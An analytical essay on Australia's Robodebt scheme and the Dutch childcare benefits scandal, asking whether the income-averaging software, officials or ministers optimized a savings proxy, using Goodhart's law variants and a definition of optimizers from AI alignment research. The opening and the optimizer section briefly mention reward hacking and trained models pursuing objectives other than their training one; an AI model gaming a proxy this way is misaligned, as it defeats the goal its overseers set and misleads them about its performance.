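# Whether the software or the institution optimized the proxy in welfare automation scandals

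## Goodhart's law and how to tell what is optimizing

Since the 2000s, several governments have used software to help find benefit overpayments. In two of the best-known cases, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, public agencies demanded large sums from people, many of whom owed far less or nothing. People often describe both as systems that were meant to pay people correctly but ended up maximizing the money they saved. Described this way, they resemble reward hacking, a known fault in machine learning in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The description doesn't specify which part of the system did the maximizing. It could have been the code, the officials who ran it, or the ministers who had promised savings to the treasury.

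### The two scandals

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of income support, which Australia pays fortnightly to people who are out of work, studying or otherwise short of money. The Department of Human Services proposed it, the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began in April of that year. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and used income averaging, dividing a person's annual income by 26 and treating the result as what they earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, concluded that this method was inaccurate and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act 1991. Estimates of the scale differ. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission, estimated that the government raised about A$1.73 billion in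 invalid debts against some 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A further settlement of A$475 million, announced in September 2025 and subject to court approval, brought the cost of repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

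The Dutch scandal concerned the childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays to parents. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the authority falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019. It stopped their allowances and reclaimed what it had already paid, and many families lost homes or jobs. The affair became public in 2018. The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and resigned over the affair in January 2021. Official figures of March 2026, in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), show that 69,000 people applied for redress and that the state recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims. Recognised victims received a little over €40,000 each on average after their full assessment. Claims for further damage are still open. The cabinet wants to finish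 the financial side by the end of 2027, but Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that it is expected to miss that date.

Those 43,000 people were recognised under rules that gave the parent's own account the benefit of the doubt, and how many of them the authority actually wronged is now disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people close to the recovery operation and on internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the recovery operation treated parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. The operation assumed that the records of such letters were incomplete,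 but the records exist and indicate that many of the letters were sent. The government rejects the figure. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën (2026) called the account incorrect and incomplete, and said that a supposed failure to reply was never a ground for recognition by itself, only one possible sign that officials had stopped an allowance without looking at the individual case. Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible, told parliament a week later that only a fresh assessment of every parent could show what difference the records make, and that she would not order one. She also conceded that the authority is unlikely to have lost parents' replies on a large scale, and that about 34,000 parents owe their recognition, for at least one year, to a finding of institutional bias, which NRC's sources doubt. The 20,000 therefore remains a contested journalistic estimate,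 with no official number to compare it with.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A welfare agency can easily count the money it recovers, but to know whether its payments are correct, it would have to establish the true circumstances of every household. A quantity that stands in for the real goal, as money recovered does for correct payment, is called a proxy, and Goodhart's law is the standard account of what goes wrong with proxies.

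The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular wording came later, is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and turns the tendency into a flat rule: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article for readers interested in AI alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code and so made lines of code a worse guide to productivity than before. Both wordings apply only to a measure that was worth something to begin with, so they don't cover a formula that gave wrong answers on its first day, before anyone had put pressure on it.

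*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are usually all called Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator wants some goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and keeps the cases where M is above a cut-off.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M favors large errors as well as large values of G, so G in the chosen cases is on average lower than M. Suppose that a benefits office estimates each household's overpayment from patchy records, that true overpayments and recording errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the errors average zero. Households whose estimates are €1,000 above average will then owe, on average, only €500 more than the average household. Better records shrink this gap, but it remains as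 long as the estimates contain random error. The office is still right to start with the largest estimates, because those households do owe more on average than the others, a general point for which Arbital credits Garrabrant. An office that ignores the effect will overestimate its savings, which is much less serious than charging the wrong people.

The extremal variant is worse. The link between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values, either because the original model was too simple or because something different produces the extreme cases. An office might learn from everyday files that a gap between a claimant's declared income and the income in the tax records usually means an undeclared job. But the few very large gaps may come mostly from clerical errors that record two people's earnings under one identity number. In that case, an office that investigates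 only the largest gaps will mostly pursue people who have hidden nothing.

Both of these variants can arise when a regulator only selects among existing cases, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose a ministry notices that the offices that close the most files also make the fewest payment errors, because experienced staff do both, and it orders every office to close more files. Closures rise, but the error rate does not change because the order did not make staff more experienced.

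In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims react to the measure. A dishonest childcare agency that works out which claims the authority inspects can file claims that fall just outside the criteria. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive by rewarding the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Similarly, if caseworkers earned a bonus for every debt letter, they could split one debt across three letters.

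The four variants often occur together. In each, by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, optimization breaks the relationship between the proxy and the optimizer's intended goal. Anyone who calls a benefits scandal a case of Goodhart's law is therefore claiming that someone or something in it was optimizing, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Optimizers and things that only serve a purpose

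The clearest definition of an optimizer comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A thing can serve a purpose without being an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose one that held water.

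On this view, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues argue that any object, even a brick, can be described as having an objective, if only that of doing exactly what it does. For things that are not optimizers, they consider such descriptions neither interesting nor useful, and saying that the bottle cap minimizes spillage is one example.

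Like the bottle cap, the arithmetic in a benefits system does not optimize anything. It divides or subtracts one number from another and compares the answer with a limit. Its errors may favour the treasury, and someone may have chosen it for that reason, so it may serve a savings target very well. But the calculation does not compare alternatives or include a target, and it would produce the same output if the treasury lost money on every case. Selection can have the same effect as design. A harsh office routine may survive several rounds of budget cuts because it brings in money, although nobody in the office aims at money. If so, the budget cuts selected the routine, much as evolution selected the growth habits of plants, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as not "trying" to achieve anything.

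When software learns from data, the learning algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches for model settings that lower the error. The finished model generally is not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which are optimized for accuracy in training but do not themselves optimize. (They worry mainly about the exception, a trained model that runs its own search and may pursue a different objective from the one used in training.) Like those classifiers, a model that uses fixed arithmetic to turn the details of a benefit claim into a risk score does not itself optimize.

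The definition suits algorithms, which one can open and read. A ministry has no source code, only budgets, minutes, targets and the testimony of its staff. For people and organizations a working definition has to rest on what such records can show: an optimizer is a person, organization or process that chooses among options by how they score and adjusts its choices to raise the score. This is looser than the original, since nobody has to find the objective written down inside the system. In another respect it is stricter. A planning program that scores ten plans in advance and picks the best is an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues even if it never learns how the plan turned out, whereas a minister who once picks the measure with the largest forecast saving, and never looks at the results, does not qualify here. One could reasonably object that such a minister has optimized on paper. The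 stricter version has the advantage that it separates a single bad choice from continued steering by the score, and these call for different remedies. (Some scholars argue that whole institutions are optimizers, a larger claim than the definition itself makes.)

### The four-question test

One can apply these definitions to a record by asking four questions. The first three, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' definition, determine whether a component is an optimizer. The fourth, adapted from Manheim and Garrabrant's, determines whether Goodhart's law describes the failure.

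1. What were the options? Something must have been free to vary, such as a threshold, a staffing level or a choice between policies.
2. What scored the options? There must be a quantity by which the component preferred one of them to another.
3. Did results change later choices? The record should show a decision that moved after the figures came in, and because of them.
4. Did pressure on the score damage the goal? The score must have tracked the goal at least roughly at the outset, and the attempt to raise it must have made things worse.

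One has to ask the questions about each component separately, because a system may contain one optimizer and a dozen components that don't optimize anything.

An invented example shows how an institution can optimize a proxy when its software does not. A town's housing benefit office runs a program that subtracts the income a claimant declared from the income in the tax records. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program flags the claim and the office sends a demand for repayment. Head office expects 200 demands a month. In January the threshold is €3,000 and the quota is easy to meet. After that the large gaps run out, so at the start of each month the manager lowers the threshold enough to reach 200 again.

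| Month | Threshold | Demands sent | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | €3,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| February | €2,000 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| March | €1,000 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The program fails the test. It can flag a claim or leave it alone, but it does not score those outcomes, and the number of demands sent in January does not affect how it works in February. In March it performs the same subtraction with a different number typed in. The manager passes on all three counts, choosing among possible thresholds, judging them by the count of demands against the quota, and setting a new threshold after each month's shortfall. Removing each in turn confirms this. If clerks did the subtraction by hand instead of the program, the table would look the same. If the manager went on leave and nobody changed the threshold, it would stay at €3,000 and the office would miss its quota.

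The answer to the fourth question is also yes. In January four demands in five were correct, so the number of demands was a fair guide to the overpayments the office had found. By March it indicated very little, because the manager had been trying to keep the number high. Which variant of Goodhart's law applies depends on whose goal is considered. If the manager sincerely wants to recover overpayments and trusts the count, the case is causal Goodhart, because sending more demands does not create more overpayments to find. If the goal is head office's, it may be a cobra effect, in which the manager cares about meeting the quota but not about its purpose. The quota limits the damage because the manager has no reason to send more than 200 demands, whereas a commission on each one would push the threshold towards zero.

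Small changes to the story would change the conclusion. Suppose that head office drops the quota and the threshold stays at €3,000. One demand in five is still mistaken, and people still receive bills they do not owe, but no one is optimizing and no measure has become less reliable. The problem is a bad rule, which the office could fix by replacing it or by having a clerk check each claim before the letter goes out. Or suppose that the manager lowers the threshold as before, but four demands in five remain correct all the way down to €1,000. The manager is still optimizing, but Goodhart's law does not apply because the measure has not become less reliable.

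## Robodebt: what the income-averaging calculation did

Like the program in the invented housing office, Robodebt's software compared two records of a person's income and produced a demand for money when they disagreed. But the two records covered different lengths of time. Under the Social Security Act, a person's payment for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so someone who has no work for a month gets help during that month. The tax office normally holds only a yearly total from each employer. Income averaging used that total to produce fortnightly figures that nobody had recorded.

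### From the tax record to the debt notice

Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four versions of the scheme between 2015 and 2019, but the core of the calculation stayed the same. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the 2016 online version after a wave of complaints. Centrelink is the program through which the department paid benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the version used in 2017 and 2018, and both the government and a woman suing it accepted that description. Together, the two documents give the following steps (all sums are in Australian dollars).

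1. The department matched its list of benefit recipients with tax records and obtained the pay that employers had reported for the year. It compared this with the total the person had declared while on benefit. By 2017 it first scaled the annual pay by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit, so three months on benefit counted as 25 percent of the pay.
2. If there was a discrepancy that suggested an overpayment, a letter asked the person to check the figures and explain. At first people had 21 days to respond, later 28.
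3. If the person did not reply, gave incomplete details or simply accepted the tax figure, the calculation spread the pay evenly over the period of employment that the employer had named. This was often the whole financial year, and then each fortnight received one twenty-sixth.
4. The calculation treated the averaged amount as the person's real income, worked out the benefit due for each fortnight on that basis, and compared it with what the department had paid.
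5. The difference became a debt. The department sent a notice, in many cases with a 10 percent penalty on top, and could later use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

The third step affected people who had answered in good faith. The early letters asked recipients to "confirm" their income, and anyone who confirmed the correct annual total unknowingly agreed to averaging. A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S did this in October 2016 and received a debt of $3,777.43, which the department reduced to zero after he supplied more detail.

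### A worked example

Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights while off benefit, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit, earning nothing. They report everything correctly. Under an income test simpler than the real ones, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, the first $100 of income has no effect, and each further dollar cuts the benefit by 50 cents until it reaches zero at an income of $1,300.

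The person was due the full $600 in every fortnight on benefit and received it, so they owe nothing. But the employer has reported $26,000 for the whole year. That averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, which would cut the benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and the person gets a bill for 13 × $450 = $5,850.

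Averaging can increase a debt, reduce it or leave it unchanged. When fortnightly income is between $100 and $1,300, the benefit falls at a constant rate, so moving a dollar between two such fortnights on benefit does not change the year's total. Income below $100 does not reduce the benefit, so averaging can hide a real overpayment by spreading earnings thinly enough to stay under that amount. Above $1,300 the benefit is already zero, and more income cannot reduce it. Averaging moves the excess into fortnights where there is still some benefit to lose, which increases the debt. Income earned off benefit has the same effect, because there was no payment for it to reduce.

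The table applies the simplified test to four people, setting overpaid fortnights against underpaid ones.

| The person's year | Income reported | Correct debt | Debt after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off benefit at $2,000 for 13 fortnights, on benefit at $0 for 13 | All | $0 | $5,850 |
| On the books all year, alternating $300 and $700 | All | $0 | $0 |
| On the books all year, alternating $0 and $200 | None | $650 | $0 |
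| On the books all year, alternating $0 and $2,000 | All | $0 | $3,900 |

A period off benefit could also shrink a debt if the person earned less during it than while on benefit. But people usually leave unemployment payments because they have found more work, so the first row shows the more typical pattern.

If the first person's employer had told the tax office that the job ended halfway through the year, all $26,000 would have stayed in the first half and there would have been no debt. But according to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), employers could simply give the financial year instead of exact dates. Even exact start and end dates don't show gaps in between. For example, a student might work for two weeks in each holiday while the employer declares a single continuous job.

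One of Glenn's cases closely resembles the invented one. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved, and claimed unemployment benefit, but the tax data showed her in that job for the whole financial year. She received a bill for $5,874.53 even though she owed nothing.

### A filter that worked in one direction

Averaging sometimes overstates a debt and sometimes hides one. The department selected cases by looking for likely overpayments, using the size of the discrepancy and the time a person had spent on benefit, and it excluded discrepancies below a minimum. In the 2017–18 version, staff took a case further only if the provisional debt exceeded $50. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, also describes the comparison as measuring how much averaged income exceeded reported income. None of these accounts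 describes a search for people whose averaged income was lower than their reported income and whom the department might have underpaid.

In the table, the $50 rule keeps the first and last people, who owe nothing, and drops the third, who owes $650. This resembles the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which choosing the largest estimates also means choosing the largest errors.

Departmental staff set the selection rules for this filter, and the $50 limit was an instruction in the Operational Blueprint, the manual for the department's compliance officers. The choice was not outlandish, since the purpose was to find overpayments, as it had been in the older manual reviews. A one-sided filter does little harm if an officer then obtains payslips and corrects the estimate before anyone gets a bill, but under Robodebt the department could bill people based on the estimate alone.

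### How often the debts were wrong

There is no reliable figure for the share of debts that were wrong. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) and other press reports gave the best-known number, an error rate of 20 percent, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. Glenn rejected that number. The 20 percent were people who received a letter about a discrepancy, explained it, and turned out to have no debt, and the share had been similar under the old manual process, between about 17 and 26 percent from 2007 to 2010. Glenn was right that this is not an error rate, but it can't be used to defend the scheme either, because it leaves out everyone who received a false debt and failed to disprove it, including people who never saw the letter.

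The department had nothing better to offer. When Glenn's office asked whether it had modeled how many debts would come out too high and how many too low, it replied that it had not. Glenn was nevertheless satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" of the decision. That is a weak standard, since a department can meet it with a poor estimate simply by collecting less information. (The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled his investigation.)

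The indirect evidence suggests that errors were very common. According to department figures in the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, by 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with. Averaging is only sure to be right for people with steady incomes. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analyzed benefit records for the Royal Commission and reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, the share with a stable income over a financial year ranged from under 3 percent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 percent for parenting payments. More than 80 percent of those whose income varied had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight away from their average. The assumption behind the calculation was therefore untrue for the great majority of people with earnings,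 although this does not prove any single debt false, because errors can cancel out between the floor and the ceiling and some people had under-reported.

Glenn also lists five complaints in which a reassessment cut the debts from a combined $16,211 to $1,210. People with badly wrong debts have more reason to complain, so these cases can't be used to estimate the error across the whole scheme.

### Averaging by hand

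The department told Glenn's office that it had used averaging since the early 1980s, long before Robodebt. Its guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and warned that the result would be wrong for some people who had worked for only part of a year.

The annual comparison with tax records produced about 300,000 discrepancies, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer read the file, contacted the person and asked for payslips. If that failed, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. These checks could clear up trivial confusions, as when a person had declared wages from "Maccas" but the tax record used the company's proper name.

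Robodebt removed most of this. The department stopped asking employers, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for jobs held up to five years earlier. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

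The department began using the new rule a year before it introduced the software. From July 2015, in what it called an interim process, officers handled 100,000 cases by hand. They did not ask employers for records, and when someone failed to reply, they averaged the tax figure themselves. This is close to the thought experiment of replacing a program with clerks, because the officers and the software did the same arithmetic for people who did not reply. However, the interim cases were generally higher-risk, and people who did reply spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation and enter the right data.

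### The Amato case

The test case that ended the practice also involved an officer. Deanna Amato earned $24,811 at a café in the 2011–12 financial year and received Austudy, a payment for older students, from April 2012. Austaxpolicy quotes her as saying that she worked full-time for the first six months of that year, then stopped working full-time to study. She reported her earnings for each fortnight she received the payment.

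In February 2018 a compliance officer spread the café wages over the whole year, at about $950 a fortnight, and used that figure instead of the income she had reported. The officer phoned twice without reaching her, and the department's letters had gone to an address she had left in 2014. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) records a debt of $2,924.28 before the penalty, although she had received only $2,882.20 in Austudy. The debt exceeded the payments because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received nothing. In September 2018 the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87, and she first learned of the debt the following January. After she sued, the department used its powers to get records from her employer and bank, and concluded that she owed nothing.

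The government conceded before the hearing, and the Federal Court made orders by consent on 27 November 2019. The government accepted that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income over matching periods. A class action settled in 2020 extended the challenge beyond one person. In 2021, the court declared that decisions based solely on averaging were invalid, subject to certain circumstances, according to Level Twenty Seven Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*.

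The legal objection was therefore to the rule, whether software or a person applied it. According to the facts agreed in the Federal Court of Australia, the manual allowed the officer to use the income Amato had reported only after verifying it in a conversation with her. By then the department had restored some human checks, including a search of the person's file and the two phone calls, but Amato still received a false debt.

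### Was the code an optimizer?

The first question of the test is what the options were. The calculation treated a full reply differently from no reply, but the same inputs always led to the same result. Staff had fixed everything that might have varied, including the minimum discrepancy, the years covered and what to do when someone didn't reply.

The closest thing to a score for the options was the risk weighting that the department gave each discrepancy. This was a fixed formula that ranked cases by how likely they were to end in a debt. It did not compare different ways of calculating income or estimate how much money each would bring in. The weighting also mattered less as the scheme grew, because once the 20,000 riskiest files a year had gone to manual review and the next 100,000 to the interim process, the department released all the remaining files into the online system, including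 weak cases.

On the third question, the results did not change the software's later choices. Someone who supplied payslips could get a lower figure, but only because the inputs had changed, and the next person's income went through the same division. Staff redesigned the system in February 2017 after complaints and advice from the Ombudsman's office. The software also had faults, including deleted income details and earnings counted twice when employer names failed to match, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. These were programming and testing failures, and nothing in the record suggests that the code arrived at them by searching for larger debts.

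So the code fails all three questions. The strongest objection to stopping there accepts that the software did not search for anything, but argues that its effect on costs matters more, because software that removes the main limit on a bad rule isn't neutral. Before 2015, each review took so much staff time that the department did only about 20,000 a year and reserved them for the most likely overpayments. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000. Once an extra notice cost the department almost nothing, it had little reason to spare people whose discrepancies probably meant nothing. Each of those people still had to search for old payslips or pay.

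Without automation there would probably have been far fewer false debts, since even the interim process, in which officers averaged incomes by hand, covered only 100,000 cases. But notices were cheap because of the rule as well as the software. The department had stopped verifying incomes and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt. It could have used the same automation to send payroll requests to employers. The notices also cost more than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. And a low cost per notice leads an agency to send more of them only if it wants the money they bring in. Here, the 2015 budget had already counted those savings.

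## Robodebt: how ministers and officials pursued the budget savings

The savings in the 2015 budget came from an idea that officials in the Department of Human Services had been working on since 2014. Human Services ran the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. By 2014 the compliance branch of Human Services was under growing pressure to carry out more reviews, and people in government saw welfare compliance as a dependable source of money, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In June 2014 the branch proposed calculating people's entitlements from averaged tax data.

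Officials had good evidence against income averaging before any minister saw the proposal. In 2014, a lawyer in Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. That same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with amounts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or whom they favored, but the Royal Commission took it to mean that averaging overwhelmingly gave inaccurate results. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, worried that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Jason Ryman, a director, agreed with her but felt time pressure to push it forward.

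### From the minister to the Cabinet committee

Scott Morrison, later prime minister, became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he met Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, and then asked her department for a brief. By 22 January 2015 he had made it clear, in public and to senior officials in both departments, that he intended to find budget savings in his portfolio.

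Social Services objected again that month, telling Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. This was a serious obstacle because the government did not control the Senate. According to The New Daily (2022), Morrison later conceded to the Royal Commission that a hostile Senate had made it hard to change the law and that the government strongly wanted to balance the budget. The government therefore had reason to prefer a savings measure that needed no legislation.

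Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity at Human Services, dealt with the objection by rewording the brief. In a draft of 23 January he removed every reference to "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning", and to the need for a change in the law, but left the plan itself unchanged. The version that went to Morrison on 12 February mentioned legislation again, although a reader could not easily have seen that averaging was the reason for it. Morrison signed it on 20 February, authorizing Human Services to develop the proposal further with Social Services.

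The submission to Cabinet left out averaging altogether and included an assurance to ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that decides on spending and savings, approved it as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

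The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the submission was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. On this account, the false assurance was meant to protect the savings forecast. Without it, ministers would have had to choose between a fight in the Senate and a lower forecast.

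### The estimates and their assumptions

The published savings figures cover different measures. Early proposals for the scheme put the potential savings at $1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. The 2015–16 budget figure covered a whole package of welfare integrity measures, including a fraud taskforce with seconded federal police. The Royal Commission's overview puts that figure at $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt, whereas Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives $1.5 billion.

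Human Services planned to apply the scheme to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The government then extended it twice, adding two years in the 2015 mid-year budget update and three in the December 2016 update. By then the savings were a large part of the government's plan to balance the budget. It budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion from 2014–15 to 2021–22.

The net saving from a scheme like this is roughly the number of reviews, times the share that end in a debt, times the average debt, times the share of debt the department collects, minus the cost of the reviews. Because the first four quantities are multiplied together, moderately overestimating each one produces a very large error. The following figures are invented.

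| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Share ending in a debt | 80% | 50% |
| Average debt | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Share collected | 90% | 70% |
| Cost per review | $200 | $500 |
| Net saving | $992 million | −$8 million |

Nothing in the right-hand column is a disaster by itself, but together these changes wipe out a saving of almost a billion dollars.

The Royal Commission found such errors. Human Services had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It had also assumed that people would do nearly everything online, which was critical to the predicted savings because staff cost money, so the failure of the online system pushed up costs. The forecast for the later years had a further weakness. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a set of passages reprinted by the lobby group Self Employed Australia, includes the Royal Commission's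 explanation of the two extensions. They seem to have been based on the idea that because each past year had hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, each must also contain a lot of uncollected debt. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, held on the day the report came out, Shorten, as minister for government services, described the idea behind the extensions as the misconceived notion that the unreviewed discrepancies were "mountains of gold".

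The forecasters seem to have left little for others to check, so it is hard to say how much of this anyone could have caught in 2015. In two of its recommendations, the Royal Commission said the departments should write down the basis for such assumptions and give it to the Department of Finance, so that Finance can test the assumptions.

### What the scheme brought in

| 2014–15 to 2021–22 | Amount |
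|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | $4,772 million |
| Estimated savings delivered | $406.196 million |
| Estimated cost | $971.391 million |
| Net cost | $565.195 million |

These figures come from page 401 of the Royal Commission's report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the last three at the press conference with Shorten, and the Commonwealth accepted the net cost as correct. The scheme delivered about 8.5 percent of the budgeted savings and cost about $2.40 for every dollar it saved.

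Some of the cost was not foreseeable. The government would not have had to suspend the scheme, wind it back, or pay for legal fees and outside advice if the debts had been lawful. The loss is therefore not a fair measure of how the scheme looked to the people running it in, say, 2016. The gap between budgeted and actual savings is more informative. Even if the scheme had cost nothing to run, the government would have received less than a tenth of what it had budgeted for. The net cost also understates the full loss, because it is a 2023 figure and leaves out the A$475 million settlement announced in 2025.

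### Quotas and targets for staff

To produce the savings the government had forecast, Human Services had to do the reviews. Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul of the scheme because the budget targets required more interventions (reviews of individual people). The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) also reports that she said she knew by about September 2016 that the department was averaging the incomes of more people than it had intended.

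Harfield's evidence fits the Royal Commission's conclusion, reprinted by Self Employed Australia, that decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. During 2016 senior managers applied intense pressure, and the minister received reports of unprecedented numbers of reviews and the resulting savings. The briefings did not mention staff concerns or the system's faults.

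Whether individual caseworkers had quotas is less clear. In a reply to whistleblowers published in YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, the department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, said that staff on income reviews did not have to meet weekly targets. He said the "performance recovery plans" that some workers complained about were individual arrangements that labour hire firms began when an employee did not meet expectations. He had an obvious interest in denying quotas, and the Royal Commission found that the department issued its 2017 media lines without critically checking their accuracy. Still, only a target for the whole program is well supported, and a branch could pursue such a target without setting weekly totals for individual workers, for example by releasing more files into an automated system.

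### What the inquiries found about motive

The Royal Commission's report describes a powerful drive for savings when officials were designing the scheme, and it calls the projected savings a fundamental driver of the decision to put an untested idea in the budget. In her preface, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The report also found that the proposal was "precisely responsive" to the agenda Morrison had set out in private meetings and in public. The pressure to find savings to offset other spending then determined how the measure went through the budget process, so it went ahead even though its designers did not think it was ready.

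Finn Pratt, then head of Social Services, gave evidence that deciding which savings proposals to pursue involved a degree of political consideration, including whether a measure was likely to pass the Senate and whether the projected savings would be "worth the political pain". This is close to a scoring rule in which proposals score well if they offer large savings for little political trouble. Robodebt was forecast to save a lot of money and, according to the submission, did not need Senate approval.

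The people criticized gave different accounts of their own part.

- Morrison told the Royal Commission that he had not been privy to the discussions in which officials flagged the scheme as unlawful. He also said that officials had presented averaging to him as an established practice, which the Royal Commission rejected as untrue. It accepted that he could read the Cabinet submission's checklist, which indicated that the measure needed no legislation, as reflecting departmental advice. But he had signed a brief that indicated the opposite a month earlier, and it held that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking the obvious question.
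- Campbell accepted that the submission was apt to mislead and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission thought that would be an extraordinary oversight for someone so senior.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said that in 2015 she did not know Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The Royal Commission accepted this, but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the proposal.
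- Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in February 2016, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to carry out the scheme. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed it and replied that he could still have looked into the problems and raised them with a more senior minister.

Two of the officials who first developed the idea said they had thought averaging was lawful because the department had always used it. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, and could not conclude that they had intended to mislead Cabinet.

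In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 after interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert of Social Services and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it had worked to the civil standard of proof and some of their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court. NBR's *New report puts ‘Robodebt’ scandal to bed, but smell lingers* criticized the outcome for leading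 to no action and raised questions about the anti-corruption commission's effectiveness.

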